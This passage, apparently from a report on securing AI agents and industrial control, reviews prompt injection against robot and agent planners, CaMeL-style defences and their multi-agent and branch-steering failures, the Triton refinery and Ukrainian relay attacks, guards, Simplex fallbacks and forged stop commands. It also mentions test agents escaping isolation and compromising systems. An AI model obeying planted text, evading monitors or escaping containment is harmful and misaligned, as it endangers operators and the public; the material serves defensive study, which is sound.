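Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues studied this deference in more detail in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (August 2026). They photographed a table with a robot arm, three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note, then had three models plan how the arm should sort the items. They tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless control note in three layouts, with three versions of the operator's command, and repeated each combination ten times per model, for a total of 5,670 trials. The arm never moved, so the results describe only the models'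 plans.

Neither the harmless note nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever caused the errors that the attackers wanted. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the control system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the operator's command, and in 6% to 13% with Qwen3-VL-32B. These notes exploit the robot's tendency to follow its operator's instructions.

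A more detailed command made two of the models easier to mislead. Notes proposing a different sorting rule never worked when the operator simply asked for a fruit in the blue basket. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, such notes succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini, 20% with GPT-4o and 6% with Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that when the rule is explicit, there is something for the note to overwrite.

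In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's own explanation mentioned the note. The success rate therefore splits almost exactly into two factors:

*P*(success) ≈ *P*(mentions the note) × *P*(complies | mentions the note)

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies if it does | Attack succeeds | With a warning | With a second check | With text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
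| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar success rates for different reasons. GPT-4o ignored most notes but usually obeyed the ones it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more of them but more often decided in its reasoning not to obey. That may explain why a warning to ignore text in the scene eliminated nearly all of Gemini's errors but left GPT-4o with a quarter of its own. The second check, in which the same model reviewed the plan in a fresh session, helped both.

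Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, but a robot that can't read is useless for many jobs, such as finding the right medicine on a shelf. The researchers also used the same fixed notes throughout, so they didn't test the other two defences against an attacker who knew about them. Masking is hardly an option on a public road. Burbano and colleagues observe that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs, and a car can't verify the identity of a stranger holding one. They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction fits its situation.

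### Training models to rank their instructions

One defense is to train models to give each source of text the right amount of authority. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy. In its present form, system messages take priority over developer messages, then user messages, then text returned by tools.

Guo and colleagues define the rule precisely. Each source *i*, taken in order of rank, allows some set of responses *Cᵢ*. Starting with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, the model should apply

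*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if that leaves at least one response, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

Suppose the developer's instructions allow setpoints from 3 m to 6 m, and the user asks for at most 4.5 m to make room for a delivery. These instructions are compatible, so the allowed range becomes 3 m to 4.5 m. If a delivery note then contains an instruction to use 9 m, no setpoint can satisfy all three instructions, and the model ignores the one in the note.

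However, if the planted text specifies 3 m, it conflicts with nothing, and an agent using the formula alone would follow it. A ranking only settles conflicts, and many injections don't create one. For example, the user who asked for urgent emails had never forbidden the assistant to mark a message as read. A safe agent also needs a rule that text from tools has no authority unless someone entitled to give orders grants it.

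The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions". The 2025 version ranked untrusted data last, to be ignored by default, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI now describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. The company last revised the document on 18 August 2026, and the summary of that revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the ranking.

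The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, which training has to produce. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks with a clear rule from a high-ranking source, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. A second model, without safety training, wrote lower-ranking messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and kept revising them in response to its answers. A short program graded each answer, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn a reward by persuading a lenient judge. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the trained model became slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

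Across 16 tests, the full training raised the share of answers that respected the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test. The side effects were small. The model's science and mathematics scores held steady, but its win rate against an older model, o1, in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

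The internal collection was fixed, so a perfect score shows only that the model can resist those particular attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. These attacks succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though people made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). Adding a monitor that checked each answer reduced the rate to 7.1%. Most tasks tested simple rules about what the model could write, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would misuse a tool. When the researchers trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

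Attackers who adapted to each defence overcame most of the published defences that researchers tested in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues note that these included some that had been reported to stop every attack.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away completely. It compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a website form. Engineers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Developers can't separate instructions from data this way in a language model, because it only predicts what text should come next. The agency therefore advised them to assume that a model can always mistake data for instructions, and to limit the harm that could result.

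Training is a partial answer because it can make successful attacks rare enough not to matter for some uses. A mail assistant that an attacker can fool once in 10,000 tries may be acceptable, but an agent that controls a chemical plant probably isn't if the attacker can try 10,000 times unnoticed. OpenAI also surrounds its models with monitors, requests for the user's approval and isolated environments for running code. A more ambitious approach starts from the agency's premise and moves the boundary out of the model into the program around it.

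### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program, and Peters-Gill and colleagues explain how these parts work together. Suppose the user asks the agent to read tonight's delivery note and choose a setpoint that leaves enough room in the tank.

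The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the delivery note. It writes a short program that fetches the note, gets the delivery's volume from it, calculates a setpoint and sends that to the controller. The ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs these steps in order. To get the volume, it passes the note to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. It stores the reader's answer in a variable whose value the planner never receives. The interpreter tracks the source of each value and checks the values against a security policy before each tool call. The policy might forbid the agent to send private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

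If the delivery note contains planted orders, the reader may mistake them for real ones, but it can only return a wrong value, because the program already fixes which tools the agent will use and when. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows but can't add a branch.

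Unlike a success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker. It does depend on a genuine request from the user, accurate tool descriptions and an interpreter that tracks data correctly. The present software doesn't fully meet the last condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues report another team's finding that the interpreter can mark a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition influenced it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language in which the plans are written, and recommends a simpler language that programs can analyse more reliably.

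#### False values in a sound plan

CaMeL doesn't verify that the delivery note is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tank has a floor area of 100 m² and the plan is meant to bring the level to 6 m after the delivery. A delivery of 250 m³ raises the level by 2.5 m, so the correct setpoint beforehand is 3.5 m. If an attacker changes the volume in the note to 50 m³, the plan calculates a rise of only 0.5 m and sets the level to 5.5 m. That setpoint is within the permitted range of 3 m to 6 m, and the plan follows the steps the user wanted. The real delivery then raises the level to 8 m, where the trip shuts off the inflow.

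The planted note contained no order, so this is a false reading. A policy could reduce the risk by requiring the volume to come from the company's own order system, which would force the attacker to break into a second channel. But whoever writes the policy has to foresee which values matter.

The design may make some false values harder to notice. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a group of failures in which an agent asked another for data on a particular machine or period, received data for a different one, and carried on. It had written its program before the answer arrived and hadn't included a step to check it. The Claude models in Xia's power grid did well largely because they looked at the situation and chose to read extra meters. A planner that can't see the data can make such a check only if it thinks of it in advance.

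#### What the separation costs

In most of the tasks that CaMeL agents fail, the agent learns that it needs another step only after it sees a result. An ordinary agent can change its plan at that point, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches its planner wrote.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test in which a coordinating agent and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors would reveal an overheating compressor. They ran each agent with and without CaMeL, using five models of different strengths. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It should keep shrinking if stronger models continue to write better plans, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

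#### Several agents, each secure on its own

The same researchers showed that a team of CaMeL agents can be insecure even when every member is secure. They had three agents summarise job applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and send the summary to a colleague. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction, and the agent sent the applicants' data to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

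Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any team of two or more such agents can fail in this way if it has at least one untrusted source, given a mild assumption about what users may ask for. The proof covers teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes orders from one other agent.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two separate fields. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects anything there that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving planner never sees. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of the five models:

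| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

The extra protection lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence. The researchers caution against reading much into that result, because people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The zero result for multi-CaMeL deserves more confidence, because there is also an argument for why those attacks can't work.

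#### Agents that use a screen

Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it has never seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let the planner write long plans with many fallbacks. Before each action, a separate model examines the screen and the interpreter runs a yes-or-no check on the result, such as whether the login page is open. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four for the office tasks on which researchers first tested CaMeL. On a standard test of computer use, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their ordinary performance, though some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

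The extra branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues describe an advertisement that imitates a request to accept cookies. The agent follows its plan's branch for dismissing such requests, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering. Security policies are of little use here, because the position of a click doesn't show what is being clicked. The researchers considered two checks, comparing the picture with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and built an attack that exploits the weakness of each.

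A robot with this design would face the same problem with signs. At the sorting table, it could treat a printed note as data and continue with the operator's task. But a car that must obey road workers needs a branch for their signs, and anyone who holds up a convincing sign can trigger it. The planner can reduce the danger by limiting what the branch may do. If a sign can slow or stop the car but never start it towards an occupied crossing, a false sign can't cause the collision that Burbano and colleagues produced. A false sign can still keep the car from moving, and *AuthGuard-R* cites attacks that hold a robot in place with plausible false warnings.

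## Disabled or altered safety interlocks

In most of the attacks on the tank so far, the trip at 8 m has prevented a spill. The trip is an interlock, a rule that blocks an action or forces a shutdown under stated conditions. Equipment enforces some interlocks, such as the trip, and software enforces others, such as the range of setpoints that the controller accepts from the agent. An attacker who can change an interlock can remove that protection. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi refinery reprogrammed the safety system over a network.

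### Triton at Petro Rabigh, 2017

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Its safety system used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric, which automatically halted the process when they detected dangerous conditions. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from documents and interviews, quotes the investigator Julian Gutmanis as saying that without the controllers, the plant could release toxic hydrogen sulphide or explode from high pressure and temperature.

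Each Triconex controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an American industrial security company, explains that the controller takes a processor out of service if it disagrees with the other two. The vote protects the plant against a random fault in one processor but not against a changed program, because three processors all running the attacker's program will agree.

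Engineers occasionally have to change the safety program, so the controller accepts new programs from an engineering workstation. A physical key switch on the controller is supposed to block these changes in the "run" position and allow them in the "program" position. Schneider told customers never to leave the switch in "program", but at Petro Rabigh it was in that position while the plant was running.

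According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's business network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They used stolen administrator logins to move into the plant's networks. They then used the safety system's own engineering workstation to install the malware now known as Triton on the controllers.

Accounts of how much the key mattered have changed. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes with the key in "run". A US government analysis from April 2018, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), found that the malware gave an attacker access to the controller's memory whatever the key's position. Both can be true if the key could keep the malware out but not disable it once inside. Dragos also wrote that the malware exploited no flaw in the product. Schneider later found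 a previously unknown one, and the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the company's fix to June 2018.

#### The two shutdowns

In early June 2017, one of the safety controllers tripped and halted part of the plant. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site and took the unit back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week with the intruders still in its networks.

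On the evening of 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again. Idaho National Laboratory says that six controllers began the shutdown, while E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems tripped and at least six controllers were infected. The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the investigators looked beyond the controllers and noticed unusual traffic between the business network and the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from each other. A team from Saudi Aramco, which part-owned the plant, then found the malware. Petro Rabigh was down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

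Accounts differ on whether the attackers meant to cause the August shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory writes that they "triggered" the malware, which suggests a deliberate act, but it also reports that the controllers shut down because a check comparing the program code in their redundant processors failed. The FBI blames bugs in the malware. Security Affairs quotes Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Petro Rabigh, as concluding with "moderate confidence" that the attacker shut the plant down inadvertently. Anonymous sources told E&E News the same.

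The shutdown was more likely an accident. The attackers had worked for months to get inside, and the shutdown led investigators to them. When the company added login codes sent by text message, the attackers tried to keep their access by changing the phone numbers on some accounts so that the codes came to them. Idaho National Laboratory's wording is compatible with an accident, since the attackers may have run the malware deliberately without expecting it to trip the plant. Dragos, however, considered a shutdown the easiest and most probable aim of an attack on a safety system.

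#### What the attackers probably wanted

The attackers gained control of the safety controllers and caused two shutdowns but no physical damage. The belief that they intended damage rests on inference and on allegations that no court has tested. In March 2022 the United States unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal.

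Dragos never received the files containing the malware's replacement safety logic, so it could not say what that logic would have done. Disabling a safety system does not cause an accident by itself, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed an American assessment that the malware could do great damage if combined with a second attack on the process itself. Investigators considered the whole organisation compromised, so the intruders were in a position to attempt such an attack. They would still have needed to know which safety limit to remove and whether a mechanical safeguard backed it up.

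The June shutdown was the best chance to stop the attackers. When a safety system trips though nothing is wrong, it may be broken, but someone may also have altered it, and hardware tests can miss the alteration. Dragos suggests that executives ask whether their staff could verify that nobody had modified the safety system. If the staff can't, they will find it hard to decide when it is safe to restart the plant.

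### Protective relays in Ukraine, 2016

The real target of a December 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid may also have been a safety function. Malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride disabled a major substation north of Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. The outage was smaller and shorter than the one a year earlier, and at first the attack looked mainly like an automated version of the previous one.

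In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued that the attackers had also intended to damage equipment. Their software included a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that measure the current and voltage on a line and open a breaker when a fault threatens the equipment. In Slowik's reconstruction, the malware would open the breakers, wipe the computers that showed operators the state of the grid, and then disable the relays. Operators would hurry to close the breakers by hand, as they had in 2015, and so reconnect lines that no longer had protection. A fault or surge could then wreck equipment that takes months to replace.

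The attack on the relays failed because a programming error sent its messages to the wrong addresses. The relays kept working and the crews restored power safely. Slowik inferred the plan from the code and the order of events, so the attackers' intention is less certain than the presence of the tool. Even a successful attack would have caused damage only if something then went wrong on an unprotected line.

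If Slowik is right, the attackers planned to exploit the manual restoration that had ended the 2015 outage. Manual operation remains a good fallback, but crews need to check that the protection works before they re-energise anything. Under pressure to restore power, they may skip that check, particularly if the screen that would show a failed relay is blank.

### Why a safety function should be independent

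Engineers try to make a safety function independent of the control it guards. The reason is a piece of probability:

*P*(overflow) = *P*(control fails) × *P*(trip fails | control fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank's ordinary control lets the level rise too high once in ten years, and that the trip fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that an attacker breaks in once in 50 years and that one stolen password opens both systems. The attacker can raise the setpoint and disable the trip, so almost every attack causes an overflow, and the tank now overflows about once in 48 years. A trip that is ten times more reliable improves this only to about once in 50 years, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared password.

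The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh were separate machines from those that ran the process, but the attackers could reach both through the company's networks. Dragos describes three network designs. Many plants put control and safety on one network, which saves wiring but exposes the safety controllers to any intruder there. A safer design puts the safety controllers and their workstation behind a firewall that lets data be read but not changed. Engineers then have to walk to the workstation to change the program, which is a small burden because safety programs rarely change. Complete separation is safer still, but the control system then can't use the safety sensors. For applications that need the safety system's data, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in.

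Emergency access creates a similar conflict. Older Triconex controllers had two built-in accounts that owners could not remove, because staff might need to take control of the device in a crisis. Anyone who discovered the accounts could also use them. Schneider removed the accounts from newer models and added cryptographic authentication.

If an attacker disables the tank's trip, only a physical safeguard remains, such as an overflow pipe at 9 m leading to a basin. If the inlet valve can deliver at most 300 m³ an hour and the pipe can carry more than that, the tank won't overflow, whatever the agent, the controller and the trip are doing. This is because the pipe has no program to replace and doesn't rely on a gauge reading. The protection is temporary, however, because a 1,500 m³ basin fills in five hours at that rate.

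### Rules inside an agent and checks outside it

The operator of an AI agent can put a safety rule in the agent's standing instructions, such as never to choose a setpoint above 6 m. But the model that has to obey this rule may also mistake a stranger's text for an order, so one successful injection can defeat both the agent's task and its safety rule. This is like putting an industrial safety trip inside the ordinary control program.

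*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat programs this way, checking each request for a file or network connection without trying to establish that the program is well behaved. For an agent, a separate component called a reference monitor would compare every proposed action with a policy and reject those the policy forbids. The resulting guarantee should hold for any model, including one with a hidden backdoor or bad goals. Training the model to resist attacks still helps, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

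At Petro Rabigh, two of the paper's conditions failed: the monitor must see every action, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it exempted one network command that an attacker could use to leak secrets. The paper also mentions an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both this incident and the one at the refinery, a shared component provided a way around the barrier.

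In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) directly compared rules inside the model with rules outside it. Their guard sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, it identifies the operation, its target, its effect, and the document or tool output that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises that effect. Web page content can inform the agent's reasoning but can't authorise anything. The guard can allow an action, ask the user, run it in isolation or block it. It also keeps a record to catch harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending data out.

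In one experiment the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones. They ran it without protection, with AIRGuard's rules written in the prompt, and with the guard enforcing those rules:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks wrongly treated as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
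| Rules enforced by the guard | 4% | 75% | 6% |

The rules in the prompt stopped about five attacks in a hundred, few enough that chance might explain it. Enforcement stopped 18 in a hundred, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. That drop was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 90% of the legitimate tasks without the guard and 72% with it. Only 7% of the attacks had worked on that model without the guard, and 1% worked with it. On a second set of tests, where attackers hid instructions in add-on skills, the guard cut successful attacks on Sonnet from 36.3% to 5.5%, and completed tasks fell only from 88% to 84%.

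These were fixed collections of attacks, so the rates could be worse against an attacker who studied the guard. In the two GPT models examined, most of the attacks that got through on the second set succeeded because the guard didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous. Qin and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the guard's policy and that no tool can act without going through the guard.

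The second assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that many safety checks run in the same program as the agent, with the same privileges, so an agent that controls the program can skip or undo them. He instead places the check in the core of the operating system, where the agent can't alter it. Although he built the whole operating system around this idea, he listed 59 paths by which an agent could reach the system and found that six leading to protected resources still had no check, which he reports as a known limitation. An operator who has only added a guard to an existing agent may not have such a list.

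### A simple controller in reserve

After a guard blocks an action, something must still control the plant. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but cannot be fully verified, with a simple one that can. A small switching program monitors the plant and leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still take over in time to keep the plant safe.

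At the tank, the AI agent would be the complex controller. The backup would be a short program that closes the inlet valve and then returns the level to 5 m. To keep the level from reaching the trip, the switch must hand over when the gauge reads

*h*ₛ = *L* − *ε* − *v*(Δ + *τ*)

where *L* is the limit of 8 m, *ε* the gauge's largest error, *v* the fastest possible rise, Δ the time between checks and *τ* the time the valve takes to close. With the inlet fully open and nobody drawing liquid, the level rises 3 m an hour, or 5 cm a minute. If the gauge can be wrong by 10 cm, the switch checks every minute and the valve needs nine minutes to close, then

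*h*ₛ = 8 − 0.1 − 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 7.4 m

The formula doesn't depend on the agent, so the level would stay at or below 8 m even if the agent were incompetent or under an attacker's control. Engineers therefore have to verify only the switch and the backup, not a model with billions of weights. The agent can act freely below 7.4 m, and handing over to the backup is much less disruptive than a shutdown.

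The guarantee depends on every value in the formula being correct. If the gauge reads 3 m low, the switch acts 3 m too late. If someone installs a larger supply pump, *v* is wrong. An attacker who can rewrite the switching program, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh could rewrite the safety logic, can remove the bound entirely. If the inlet valve jams, the backup cannot close it. The tank therefore still needs a trip with its own sensor and valve. A forged reading can also make the switch hand over to the backup when nothing is wrong, much as a forged shutdown order would.

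Simplex also requires a state from which the backup can still recover. A tank's physics are simple enough for designers to calculate such a state. An agent that sends emails or payments may not have one, because a backup can't recall a message once someone has read it. Designers can sometimes create one by delaying an action's effect. AIRGuard can stage an agent's changes or make them in a temporary copy of the files, so a person or program can reject them before they become permanent. Delay also works for a payment that the bank holds for a day, but not for an emergency call.

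The December 2025 guidance from nine cyber security agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, recommends a similar fallback for industrial plants. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts from AI to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's output becomes unsafe, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, in which case manual control would not work as a backup.

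The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Better models may weaken that argument. The need for independent safety systems is a further reason, and it would apply even if a model never made mistakes, because an attacker might still feed it false readings or replace its weights. Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds or separate sensors to bring in a person, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it.

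### Limits that cannot judge context

A fixed limit works badly when the right action depends on the situation. Suppose the tank supplies water to fire hoses. During a fire, an operator might want the level as high as possible, and a trip that shut off the inflow because of a faulty sensor could do more harm than a spill. This problem comes up all the time with software agents. Sending a customer's file to an outside address may be theft or what the customer asked for, and a fixed rule about file transfers can't separate the two cases.

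Son's experiments support the objection. He tested his system on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous, and scored it with F1, which combines the share of dangerous calls it caught (*R*) with the share of blocked calls that really were dangerous (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The system scored 0.789 when a language model judged the meaning of each call alongside the fixed rules, and 0.357 with the fixed rules alone. The sample is small and the benchmark is Son's own, but the gap is large. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that a phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed job, whereas an agent's job changes with every request. Someone or something has to turn each request from ordinary language into a precise policy, and perfect enforcement doesn't help if that policy is wrong.

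The objection is weaker for physical limits because safety engineers study a particular process before they choose its limits. By the time they set the trip at 8 m, they have already done much of the work of judging context. They can do this because a tank has few dangerous states and those states rarely change. The designers of the fire-water tank could decide in advance that its inflow should stay on and that a large overflow pipe should handle the excess. Nobody can decide in advance how to treat every file an office agent might send.

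For those agents, a judge that understands context can work alongside fixed rules if it can only tighten them. AIRGuard, for example, can use its estimate of risk to block an action that the rules allow, but not to authorise one that they forbid. An attacker who fools the judge removes the extra protection but still has to get past the rules. Legitimate actions that the rules forbid stay blocked, and the legitimate tasks that agents failed to complete with AIRGuard show that such cases can be common.

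Someone therefore needs a way to grant exceptions, which is also a control channel. At Petro Rabigh, a key switch let engineers change the safety program when they had good reason, and it required a person to stand at the controller. But an exception lasted until somebody remembered to turn the key back. Schneider advises customers to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in "program". AIRGuard gives each permission an expiry time, after which the agent needs new authority from a trusted source. If an operator allows the agent to fill the tank above 6 m for tonight's delivery, that permission should end tonight, and the agent should not be able to renew it.

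## Forged and captured stop commands

Stopping an agent is the quickest way to withdraw its permissions. But a stop command travels over a channel like any other command, so an attacker may be able to forge or block it. An attacker who can do both has captured the stop switch and decides which of the agent's actions go ahead.

In their survey of attacks on robots, Liu, Guo and colleagues treat the logic that makes a robot halt or freeze as a target in its own right. A forged stop at the tank closes the inlet valve. Nothing spills, but customers keep drawing liquid until the tank runs dry. The August 2017 shutdown at Petro Rabigh was also a safe stop, and the refinery lost ten days of production.

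### Emergency brakes on the railways

Polish trains apply their emergency brakes when they receive a "radio-stop" signal. At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, someone sent the signal without authorization and stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in the north-west. Traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport news site. More false stops followed elsewhere, and Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) puts the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed. The following Tuesday, false signals halted another 25 passenger trains in four provinces, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

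Police arrested two men aged 24 and 29, one of them a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on Sunday morning. The accusation covers only Sunday, so it doesn't settle who stopped the trains near Szczecin. Before the arrests, many people had suspected Russia, partly because railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reports that Poland's domestic security agency was investigating, and that an official mentioned recent Russian attempts to destabilise the country. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank.

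The brakes worked as designed, and the railway operator said that passengers on the trains stopped on Tuesday were never in danger. Radio Poland reported that anyone with very simple equipment could apparently have sent the signal. The system is open in this way because whoever first sees an obstacle on the line may have only seconds to stop a train and no time to prove who they are.

American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car reports the train's condition to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cyber security agency warned, in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, that this radio link has only weak authentication. An attacker within radio range could forge a command that stops the train suddenly or causes its brakes to fail.

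The agency knew of no attack that had used this weakness. Removing it will take the railways a long time because it lies in a standard that several manufacturers share. Siemens, one of them, said no software fix was planned, and the industry association is pursuing new equipment and protocols instead.

### Robots that stop at a false warning

A robot controlled by a language model may stop for anything that sounds like a warning, not just for one particular signal. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested how easily an attacker could exploit this by adding a short safety phrase to the robot's record of what it had heard. The attacker could play the phrase through a hidden loudspeaker or insert it by taking over the robot's speech-to-text service.

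The researchers simulated a household robot. At each decision, the model received a picture of a room, a transcript of nearby sounds, the conversation so far and a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle. It chose one of 25 actions. They tested 15 phrases, some ordering a stop and others reporting a hazard, on four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B) with seven versions of the standing instructions. One version told the model to trust what it heard, and the other six were meant to make it more careful.

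With the trusting instructions, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Without an attack, it stopped needlessly less than 0.5% of the time. The table shows averages over the four models for the same five phrases. "Any disruption" includes false alarms to people and replies that acknowledge the warning but don't advance the task.

| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
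|---|---|---|
| Trust audio | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a series of checks | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for repeated warnings | 9% | 41% |

Several instructions reduced stops but left the robot delayed in other ways. When Qwen was told to distrust audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning. Qwen often stalled without an attack too, so Steinberg and Gal put the attack's net effect on disruption at 31.5 percentage points. False alarms are also harmful because people who receive too many learn to ignore them.

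The instruction to distrust audio also made the robots unsafe, because all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A false warning can contain the same words as a true one, so the model needs other evidence to tell them apart. False warnings about hazards that a camera would show, such as a spill, rarely worked. A reported fault inside the motor worked more often, because the robot had no temperature reading to check it against. The instruction about registered voices failed for a similar reason, since the model received only a transcript and couldn't check the voice.

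The models were also too quick to treat warnings as independent. Among the six most effective phrases, one phrase stopped InternVL in 38% of trials, two different phrases in 66%, and the same phrase repeated in 36%. GPT-5-Nano's rate rose from 65% with one phrase to 97% with two different ones. Two warnings from separate sensors would be stronger evidence than one, but here both came from the same attacker.

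Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, about as often as the original (13.8%), so at least in that model, the weakness seems to come from a general readiness to follow instructions. The experiments used no physical robot, and two of the models are small, fast versions of their families, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, though a better model would still have to deal with forged commands worded identically to real ones.

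### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

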